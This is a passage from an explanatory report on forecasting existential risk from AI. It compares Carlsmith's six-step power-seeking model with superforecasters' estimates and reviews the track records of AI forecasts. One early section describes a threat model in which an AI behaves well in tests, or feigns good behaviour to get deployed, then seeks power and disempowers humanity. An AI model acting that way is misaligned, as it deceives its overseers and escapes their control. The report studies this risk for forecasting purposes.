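Forecasters can also break a catastrophe into steps that may be easier to judge. Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He set out six claims that together would mean an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of its superforecasters to do the same. The table shows the group's median probabilities from May 2023.

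| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
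| Their power grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives scientific research, military strategy and persuasion as examples of tasks that bring power.

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the last three. This difference would not be visible from their overall figures alone. They disagree most about disempowerment, to which Carlsmith gives a probability eight times theirs. It would therefore be useful for the two sides to discuss whether people could stop a power-seeking AI. The last step is partly a question of values, so evidence may never settle it.

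The reference class problem reappears within the steps. The fourth step depends partly on whether companies will deploy AI systems that might seek power. Carlsmith doesn't expect them to knowingly deploy a system that obviously misbehaves, because such a system wouldn't be useful. He worries more about a system that behaves well in tests and then encounters a situation the tests didn't cover, or one that behaves well in order to be deployed.

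He compares this to scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than humans, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for designing vaccines and military strategies. Even if everyone knew that the chimps might seize power given the chance, it would be hard not to use them during a pandemic, or when a rival country was already using theirs.

To judge how careful companies will be, a forecaster could look at climate change, where polluters don't bear the full cost of the damage they cause. But Carlsmith also mentions drug companies, which compete to be first without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability. A forecaster who thinks of polluters will give this step a higher probability than one who thinks of drug companies.

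Small differences of this kind compound quickly. If a forecaster gives each of the six steps a probability of 0.4, the overall risk is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. With 0.6 for each step it is 4.7%, and with 0.8 it is 26%. Doubling the probability of each step from 0.4 to 0.8 makes the overall risk 64 times as high.

### Why multiplying can mislead

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to titotal, Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. Trump won, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between the stages. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances in the later ones should rise.

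Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. He has a 50% chance of surviving the first stage, just as Silver assumed. But his chance of surviving all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%,

and not 0.5⁶, which is 1.6%.

Carlsmith's method avoids this mistake if people judge each step as though all the earlier ones had happened. That is hard to do, and critics argue that breaking a risk into many steps therefore biases the answer downwards. The superforecasters' results fit this criticism. Their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but their overall forecast was 1%. Part of the gap could arise because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' own products.

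### Averaging over uncertain steps

People who give a single number for each step may be very unsure of it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition, tries to account for this. The author asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI had already arrived. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave a risk of 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the results. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is roughly the geometric mean of the simulated risks.

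Many results are low because a low answer for one step pulls down the whole product, and high answers for other steps can't offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, and adding a step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

Someone who accepts the simulated risks as a fair picture of the possibilities should use their ordinary average as the probability of catastrophe, not the geometric mean of 1.6%. The same was true of the two camps in FRI's adversarial collaboration. In the essay, the ordinary average was about 15%, close to the 18.7% from multiplying the average answers.

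The method comes from a study of why humans have seen no aliens, where an average can mislead. If a coin toss decided whether there were ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. The AI simulations, however, produce probabilities, so averaging them gives the overall chance of catastrophe.

The simulations also combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about containing a dangerous AI, although the same people may tend to be pessimistic about both. The author admits that the method is very sensitive to correlations between steps. When the 42 people estimated the total risk directly, their average was 23.2%.

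The spread of results is more useful than the headline figure because it shows which steps matter most. The low-risk and high-risk simulations differed greatly in how likely people were to contain a misaligned AI before it disempowered humanity. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failure at 75.9%, compared with 57% for the whole group. Carlsmith and the superforecasters also disagreed most about disempowerment.

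### Paths the model leaves out

Carlsmith's calculation covers only catastrophes caused by AI systems that seek power, and only those before 2070. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gives the example of a country using AI to wage a genocidal war, which neither model counts. So even if all of Carlsmith's probabilities were correct, their product would only be a lower limit on the total risk from AI. A later deadline also raises the estimate. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their figure for a catastrophe by 2070, even without counting worlds where AGI arrives after 2070.

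A model can also leave out repeated chances of the same disaster. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its calculation assumes only one AGI is ever built. If 20 systems each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If a shared flaw meant that either all of them failed or none did, the risk would stay at 2%. Carlsmith notes that small risks from many deployments can accumulate, but also that the safety of different systems may be correlated.

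Some critics of Carlsmith's report think several things must go right for us to survive. One reviewer who took this view put the risk of catastrophe above 77%. If survival depends on six things that each have an 80% chance of going right, the chance of survival is 26% and the risk is 74%. In Carlsmith's report, catastrophe is the outcome that depends on six steps, so giving each step an 80% chance puts the risk at 26%.

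Forecasters also need to allow for the possibility that their model is wrong, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued. Suppose a model puts the risk at 0.1%, but the forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and that the risk would then be 5%. The overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

Most of this comes from the 10% and the 5%, which the model can't supply. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that any forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice will therefore be guessing.

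### Questions with better classes

Many AI governance questions are more ordinary than extinction and do have useful classes of past events. An official estimating how long the EU would take to adopt a new law on AI could look at its earlier laws on digital technology. The EU took a little over four years to adopt its data protection regulation after the European Commission proposed it in 2012. The AI Act, proposed in 2021, took a little over three years, and the Digital Services Act, proposed in 2020, took just under two.

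Two to four years is therefore a reasonable starting range, but only for proposals that pass. To estimate how likely a law is to pass, the official also has to count proposals that failed. For example, the Commission proposed AI liability rules in 2022 but said in 2025 that it would withdraw them. The range would be a poor guide in an emergency, when legislatures can act much faster. It also doesn't help predict whether the law would make AI safer.

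The growth of computing power is also easier to forecast than a catastrophe. Suppose the amount used to build the largest AI systems has been growing fourfold a year. If growth slows to threefold, a forecast that extrapolated the old trend will be too high by a factor of about four after five years and 18 after ten. A five-year forecast could still help officials estimate when many more systems will cross a legal threshold based on computing power.

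It would be much less help in predicting what those systems can do. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 nearly quadrupled. Even with a perfect forecast of computing power, he would not have known how much of it AGI needs.

Officials are in the best position when they make many similar forecasts at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical methods can then keep the reference class problem small, though they can't solve it for an individual case. For example, a regulator with 5,000 reports of AI incidents could predict which ones will turn out to be serious. It could then compare its predictions with the results for each group with enough reports, such as medical systems or small companies, and correct the predictions for groups where they were off.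 The regulator still wouldn't know the true probability for any one report, but it could decide which ones to investigate first.

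## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

People can still judge forecasts about AI by how earlier ones turned out, even without an agreed reference class or a reliable model. In recent years, forecasters have underestimated AI on academic tests and often overestimated it in practical use. In the largest tournament on the subject, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended current trends.

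### Early promises

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would pass for human 30% of the time in short typed conversations. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after Simon's prediction.

Famous cases make a poor sample because people remember the most embarrassing predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger sample of 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, which researchers had found by searching the literature for AI predictions made since the 1950s. Armstrong converted each prediction to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. Gaps of 50 years between the predicted dates were common.

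Just over a third of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. That is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the forecaster's career. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered around the same timeframe. People who say "20 years" today may still be right, but the pattern suggests that many of the dates had little basis in evidence about AI.

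Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this finding to a spreadsheet error, and both men accept the correction. They had used a column that recorded how people made their predictions instead of who they were, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil appeared as both an expert and a non-expert. When Armstrong redid the comparison, 54% of predictions by people working on AGI gave dates 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The comparison cannot show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived.

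### Tournament questions that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 questions from the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2022 tournament, had resolved. FRI counts 172 questions in all, apparently by treating each date or part of the original 59 separately. Four of the resolved questions concerned what AI systems could do. Three of these were about the benchmarks MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows FRI's figures for the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

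| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four results are treated as independent, the experts' forecasts gave the full set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' forecasts did. But rapid improvement in large language models drove all four results, so anyone who failed to foresee it was likely to get all four wrong. The results are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

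Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off.

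Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 unrelated disasters, each with a 3% chance of happening. Someone who correctly answers 3% every time scores slightly worse on each disaster that doesn't happen than someone who answers 0%. The chance that none of the 20 happens is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, so the person who answers 0% wins more often than not, and the person who answers 3% wins only if at least one disaster happens.

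The no-change rule can therefore win a tournament and still be useless to a government that wants warning of a catastrophe. It would also have missed all four AI results. Extending the trend is a stronger baseline, and even the median of all participants' forecasts did not clearly beat it. That median was still about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public.

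### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus has a longer record on AI, and analysts disagree about how good it is. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, concluded that the site "narrowly beats chance". Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament's questions in 2019, and 69 of the 111 had resolved by June 2023. Prieto defined chance as spreading probability evenly over all the answers a question allowed. About 70% of Metaculus's closing forecasts beat this baseline. The closing forecasts had an average log score of 0.70, where chance scores zero and higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions with numerical answers. Convergence Analysis, a research group, cites this result as evidence that AI governance has a forecasting problem.

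Part of the gap may come from how people write questions. If a question about tomorrow's temperature in London allows any answer from −50°C to 50°C, almost any sensible forecast will beat one that spreads probability evenly across that range. The AI questions may have allowed narrower ranges than most. Prieto suggests that the questions may also have been harder or attracted less careful forecasters. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

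Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred (2023), who worked at Metaculus, defend its record in *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*. On 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the community's average Brier score was 0.207, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. Metaculus's own forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, scored 0.182. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the community's forecasts were clearly better than uninformed guesses. A well-calibrated forecaster who was 71% sure of every answer would expect to score about the same as the community.

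On 88 questions with numerical answers, the community had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly. The CRPS is the average Brier score over every question of the form "Will the answer be below x?", so lower is better.

The choice of score may partly explain why the two verdicts differ. Suppose the possible answers to a question run from 0 to 100, and a forecaster spreads all their probability evenly between 40 and 50. If the answer is 52, the log score is infinitely bad because the forecaster ruled that answer out. The CRPS, where lower is better, is 0.053 because 52 is close to 50. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range would score 0.084. A reply to a reader's comment on the Metaculus article acknowledges that the community was overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. The CRPS is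 a reasonable guide for an official who needs a rough figure, but the log score matters more to one who wants to know which outcomes to rule out.

Forecasts on yes-or-no questions can also beat a constant 50% without showing much skill. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) covers 41 questions about whether an AI development would happen by a given date. The Metaculus community expected about 17 of the developments to happen, and 11 did. Its Brier score was 0.203, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But giving every question the same probability, anywhere from 19% to 34%, would have scored at least as well as the community did. The community's forecasts therefore did little to separate the developments that happened from those that did not. Nobody knew beforehand that 27% would happen, but it was reasonable to guess that most would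 miss their deadlines.

The community was also overconfident on numerical questions. Its ranges should have contained the answer half the time, but they contained only two of 16 answers. Eight of the 16 pointed to faster progress than expected and eight to slower. Dillon's record is also incomplete. A person who wrote many of the site's AI questions said he would soon settle up to 40 that were overdue, but 18 months later he had not.

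Metaculus also seems to do worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites a comparison by the forecaster Vasco Grilo covering 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus beat Laplace's rule by 1.25 points across all the questions and by 0.88 on those about AI.

### Milestones from the researcher surveys

Alexander also graded the AI Impacts surveys, which asked AI researchers about human-level AI and 32 milestones ranging from folding laundry to writing a hit song. For each milestone, he compared the year by which the median researcher in 2016 saw a 50% chance of success with what had happened by 2023. Six milestones had arrived earlier than expected, and six had arrived late or were overdue. The researchers correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023. They were badly wrong about only one milestone. They had been 90%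 sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022 with mostly different researchers, and this panel seems to have done much worse. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones by 2023, all of them sooner than the panel expected. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early.

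It means little that all nine milestones came early. Alexander was writing in 2023 and the panel's earliest date for any milestone was 2024, so none could yet have been late. Three of the nine had happened before the survey, so the researchers were either wrong about the present or assumed that AI Impacts would not ask about something already achieved. Excluding those three leaves 29 real forecasts. If these had been well calibrated, fewer than three of the milestones should have arrived before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance. At least five did, but ChatGPT alone achieved five milestones, three months after the survey closed. The 2022 panel's failure to foresee ChatGPT is weaker evidence of a general tendency to underestimate AI than several unrelated misses would be.

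The grading also involves judgement. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey counts two milestones as achieved that his table for 2022 does not: transcribing accented speech as well as a human, and turning a video into a 3D model. Without them, the 2016 panel's record would be four early and six late.

The dates are another reason to doubt the forecasts. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and another six exactly ten. Respondents seem to have chosen a round number that matched how hard each task sounded. Alexander suspects that they would give much the same number of years whenever they were asked, and the typical date did slip by three years between the two surveys. When people forecast this way, their accuracy depends heavily on when they are asked.

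The later panel probably did better on maths. In 2016, researchers expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a maths contest for North American university students, in 2051, while the 2022 panel expected this in 2027. The Olympiad result of 2025 suggests that 2051 was decades too late. Fifteen of the 2016 forecasts gave 2026 as the date, so grading the whole list again now would be much more informative than Alexander's grading could be.

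### Test scores and practical effects

Metaculus forecasters, like the XPT's participants, underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems. But Prieto found that they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the value of technology companies. When Prieto pooled all the questions, the errors cancelled out and the forecasts looked unbiased.

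One explanation is that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto considers this explanation but doubts that the tournament can support it. One of its measures of computing power covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers that researchers post in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

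Randomised trials give clearer evidence. Forecasters in FRI's biosecurity studies underestimated how soon AI would match experts on a written virology test, but overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. In 2025 the testing group METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not others. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%, and economists and machine learning researchers surveyed by METR expected a cut of nearly 40%. Both forecasts got the direction wrong, as tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% longer. The trial was small and used tools from early 2025, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

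Driverless cars are a more familiar example. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Company heads have commercial reasons to be optimistic, so such promises are weak evidence about forecasters in general. But the AI researchers of 2016, who had no such reasons, were also too optimistic when they expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021.

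People have also underestimated AI outside of tests. In a yearly survey that began in 2025, hundreds of people forecast AI benchmark scores and company revenue about a year ahead. In the first round, revenue grew faster than they expected. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for AI, though it may not reflect how much more they produce with it.

An official who responded to the benchmark results by shifting every AI forecast earlier would have made the errors about robotaxis and programmers worse. Correcting a forecast based on past errors on the same kind of question is safer, but many kinds of question have too few past forecasts to do this.

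### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, gives dates for practical effects as well as test scores. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month as AI takes over its research. In early 2026 its authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described.

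By June 2027 in the scenario, 26 months after publication, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 26 / 0.65 = 40 months and happen in August 2028. The calculation assumes a steady pace, but progress speeds up in the scenario as AI does more of the research.

This is a self-assessment, and the result depends on which measures are averaged. Measuring the pace is still fairer than counting hits and misses, because a scenario with so many details is almost certain to get something wrong. Critics can cite the result to say that the dates were too early, and supporters can cite it to say that events are following the path the scenario described. The scenario's boldest claims are about 2027 and later, so nobody can score them yet.

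### Laws, treaties and company decisions

None of these studies gives a separate score for forecasts of governance events, such as whether a country will pass an AI law, sign a treaty or delay one of its own rules, or whether a company will pause development. Mühlbacher and colleagues say that Metaculus's AI questions cover legislation, export bans and company strategy, but they group these topics with research and hardware. They also warn that a good record across all the questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. An official therefore cannot use these scores to decide how far to trust a forecast that an AI bill will pass.

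IARPA's forecasting tournament is the nearest substitute for direct evidence on AI governance forecasts. Its forecasters were well calibrated on political events that mostly resolved within a year, which gives reason to hope that people can forecast a vote due in the next few months. The tournament is much weaker evidence that people can forecast how governments will respond to technology that does not exist yet.

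A track record for forecasts of governance events would need a carefully chosen baseline. Suppose one in ten AI bills becomes law. Someone who knows only this and gives every bill a 10% chance will get a Brier score of 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, so a forecaster would have to score below 0.09 to show skill at judging particular bills.

Suppose this forecaster can pick out the fifth of bills that have a 30% chance, and knows that the rest have a 5% chance. The expected score is then

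0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.08.

The improvement is only 0.01, even though the forecaster has identified a group of bills six times as likely to pass as the others. Luck affects the score for a single bill much more than this. The expected improvement would reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance, only after nearly 300 bills.

US state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, enough for researchers to build a track record of forecasts about state laws. International AI treaties and pauses by leading companies are too rare for this. Forecasters who do well on state bills may have learned how legislatures work, which would not help them much in predicting when a company will halt a training run.

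### How AI forecasters compare with people

AI systems now make forecasts, and on short-range questions they have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the crowd but did worse than expert forecasters.

The gap between AI systems and top human forecasters has since narrowed. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI systems with ten of its Pros, forecasters with outstanding records on the site, on the same 99 questions. On a scale where zero means the teams did equally well, the AI team averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

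The new interval includes zero, so the tournament cannot show which team was better. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the AI team won many of its questions by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every AI system. The AI team did slightly better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. There were only 21 numerical questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so that pattern could easily be due to chance.

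In 2026, FRI made the stronger claim that several AI models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices. Nobody knows the outcomes when the questions are asked, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training.

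Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' side of the comparison dates from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and seldom revised their forecasts, which is not how they normally work. The AI systems may be copying the market prices they are shown. FRI itself had found that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

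Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But researchers can test both objections by giving AI systems and teams of people the same new questions without showing either group the market prices. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Whether AI systems copy market prices matters for governance because a system that relies on them has little to offer on questions that few people trade on.

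Other claims that AI has matched superforecasters rest on weaker evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus, explains that the researchers mostly tested models on questions that had already resolved. A model may have learned the outcome during training, or a search engine may have returned an article written afterwards. Models could not reliably pretend not to know the outcome when researchers told them to.

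Whether people or machines forecast more accurately may also matter less as people start using AI to forecast. The same review cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an AI assistant improved human accuracy by 24% to 28%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. Typical questions in the 2026 tournament asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. An AI system can practise on thousands of such questions and learn from the answers. But it has no more past answers to learn from than the Pros do when the question is whether a treaty signed in 2030 will prevent a catastrophe by 2100.

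## Does accuracy on short-range questions show whom to trust about catastrophe?

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet. But if skill on near questions carries over to distant ones, officials could see who was most accurate about 2024 and give more weight to those forecasters' views on catastrophe. FRI ran the XPT partly to find out whether this would work.

### The XPT's own test

Once 38 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on them and compared the scores with their earlier forecasts of risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. An official who identified the most accurate participants would therefore have learned little about whether to worry more or less than the rest of the group.

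A very strong link between accuracy and beliefs about risk should have shown up in this study. The study might have missed a moderate link, because 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly. Suppose, as an invented example, that only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. The measured correlation would then be half the true one, so a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. If all 169 participants were in the comparison, chance alone could move a correlation by about that much in either direction, so the study could easily miss the link.

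The participants were also similar in skill. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 below the median participant. Such a narrow range can hide a link between accuracy and risk estimates, just as a study of professional basketball players might find little connection between height and points scored because nearly all of them are tall. Only four of the 38 questions were about what AI could do, too few to show whether people who understand AI progress tend to give higher or lower risk estimates.

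Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate short-range forecasters believe about 2100, and readers would still have had to assume that the forecasters' skill extends that far. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take the announcement seriously, because predicting elections is so unlike predicting aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has correctly predicted AI milestones has earned some trust on the next one, but they think extinction is too different for any record to carry over.

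More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, so it would not change most people's opinion of the two groups.

### How far ahead does skill last?

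Tetlock wrote in 2015, in a passage Sempere quotes, that the accuracy of the experts in his original study "declined toward chance five years out". He agreed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the writer Nassim Taleb that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from obvious events and lucky hits. But most of the forecasts in Tetlock's study looked one, three or five years ahead. The study showed that accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, at a rate that varied with the subject, and it provided little evidence about accuracy beyond five years.

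Forecasters may also fail to notice how quickly their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes a New York Fed analysis of decades of professional economic forecasts. The forecasters were fairly accurate about the near term but overconfident a year or two out, because they underestimated how much underlying conditions could change.

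Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, which he could score in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, and which would have border changes or lose territory to a breakaway movement. The scores below are average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

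| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Always giving the true base rate | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The last row is a demanding comparison because it uses the actual frequency of changes, which nobody could have known beforehand. Specialists in nuclear proliferation still beat it by a wide margin at 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% probability to countries that later declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in borders had no such advantage over non-specialists, and errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors on nuclear weapons.

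This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast world politics 25 years ahead, but it is limited. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) account for every nuclear declaration in the data. Tetlock and colleagues themselves say that whatever predictability they found came from asking easy questions about a calm period of history.

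They suggest that the nuclear specialists did well because they knew what to look for, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme, felt threatened, or could be swayed by allies or sanctions. The engineering of a bomb is also much better understood than the causes of secession. Someone forecasting a catastrophe caused by AI has no list of warning signs confirmed by past cases, so the border specialists are probably the closer comparison.

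### Why slow-moving variables flatter a forecaster

Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting. They wanted outcomes that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and left out countries like Iceland that would never build a nuclear bomb. Five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) ended in a change.

A forecaster who knows nothing about these countries and answers 0% every time gets 37 of the 42 right. Each correct answer scores 0 and each wrong one scores 1, so the average is 5/42, or 0.12, less than half the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If only 2% of cases had changed, the same answers would have scored 0.02. Sempere says that a score of 0.07 at 25 years "isn't terrible". It is more useful to compare that score with 0.12, which the forecasters beat, because comparing it with 0.25 would greatly overestimate their skill.

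The choice of questions can even make distant events look easier to predict than near ones. The blogger niplav analysed forecasts from Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, and found that longer-running questions generally received slightly more accurate predictions, though the correlations were close to zero. Within a single question, however, earlier forecasts were less accurate than later ones. The two results probably differ because people who write ten-year questions choose different subjects from people who write ten-day ones.

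Older long-range forecasts don't help much either. Open Philanthropy notes that many were too imprecise to score, and that even a precise one may be impossible to check if the agency that published the relevant figures no longer publishes them.

### The reward for expecting little change

Sempere suspects that people who practise on short-range questions learn habits that could mislead them about distant ones. For example, "things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for a question that closes next month but may be bad for one about 2060. Forecasters who have absorbed it as an intuition may not remember where they got it.

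His example is a world with a 2% chance of a great disaster, such as a pandemic, each year. One forecaster says 2% every year and another says 0%. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, the first gets a penalty of 2 × 0.02² = 0.0008 for each year without a disaster, and the second gets none. The forecaster who is right about the risk therefore trails until the disaster arrives, which takes 50 years on average. The chance that this forecaster is still trailing is 82% after ten years (0.98¹⁰) and 36% after 50.

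If the disaster comes in the fiftieth year, the forecaster who said 2% has a total penalty of 49 × 0.0008 + 1.92 = 1.96, and the one who said 0% has 2.00. The Brier score thus puts the better forecaster only slightly ahead, even after the disaster. The logarithmic penalty separates them completely, because it is infinite for someone who said 0%. But until the disaster, it also puts the better forecaster behind.

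The quiet years do contain some evidence, though much less than the ranking suggests. Someone who thought each forecaster equally likely to be right should, after ten years without a disaster, put the chance that 2% was correct at

0.82 / (0.82 + 1) = 45%.

Anyone looking only at the scores would see that one person had beaten the other ten years in a row.

The 1997 forecasters faced a version of this problem when Tetlock and colleagues asked them how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

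| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war broke out, so the specialists have the better record, with an average Brier score of 0.01 for the first two periods against 0.06. If one had broken out before 2007, their score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody knows whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Tetlock and colleagues point out that any such surprise will ruin the best forecasters' records if they were more dismissive of the danger than everyone else. They recommend logarithmic scoring for these questions because it penalizes that mistake much more heavily than Brier scoring does.

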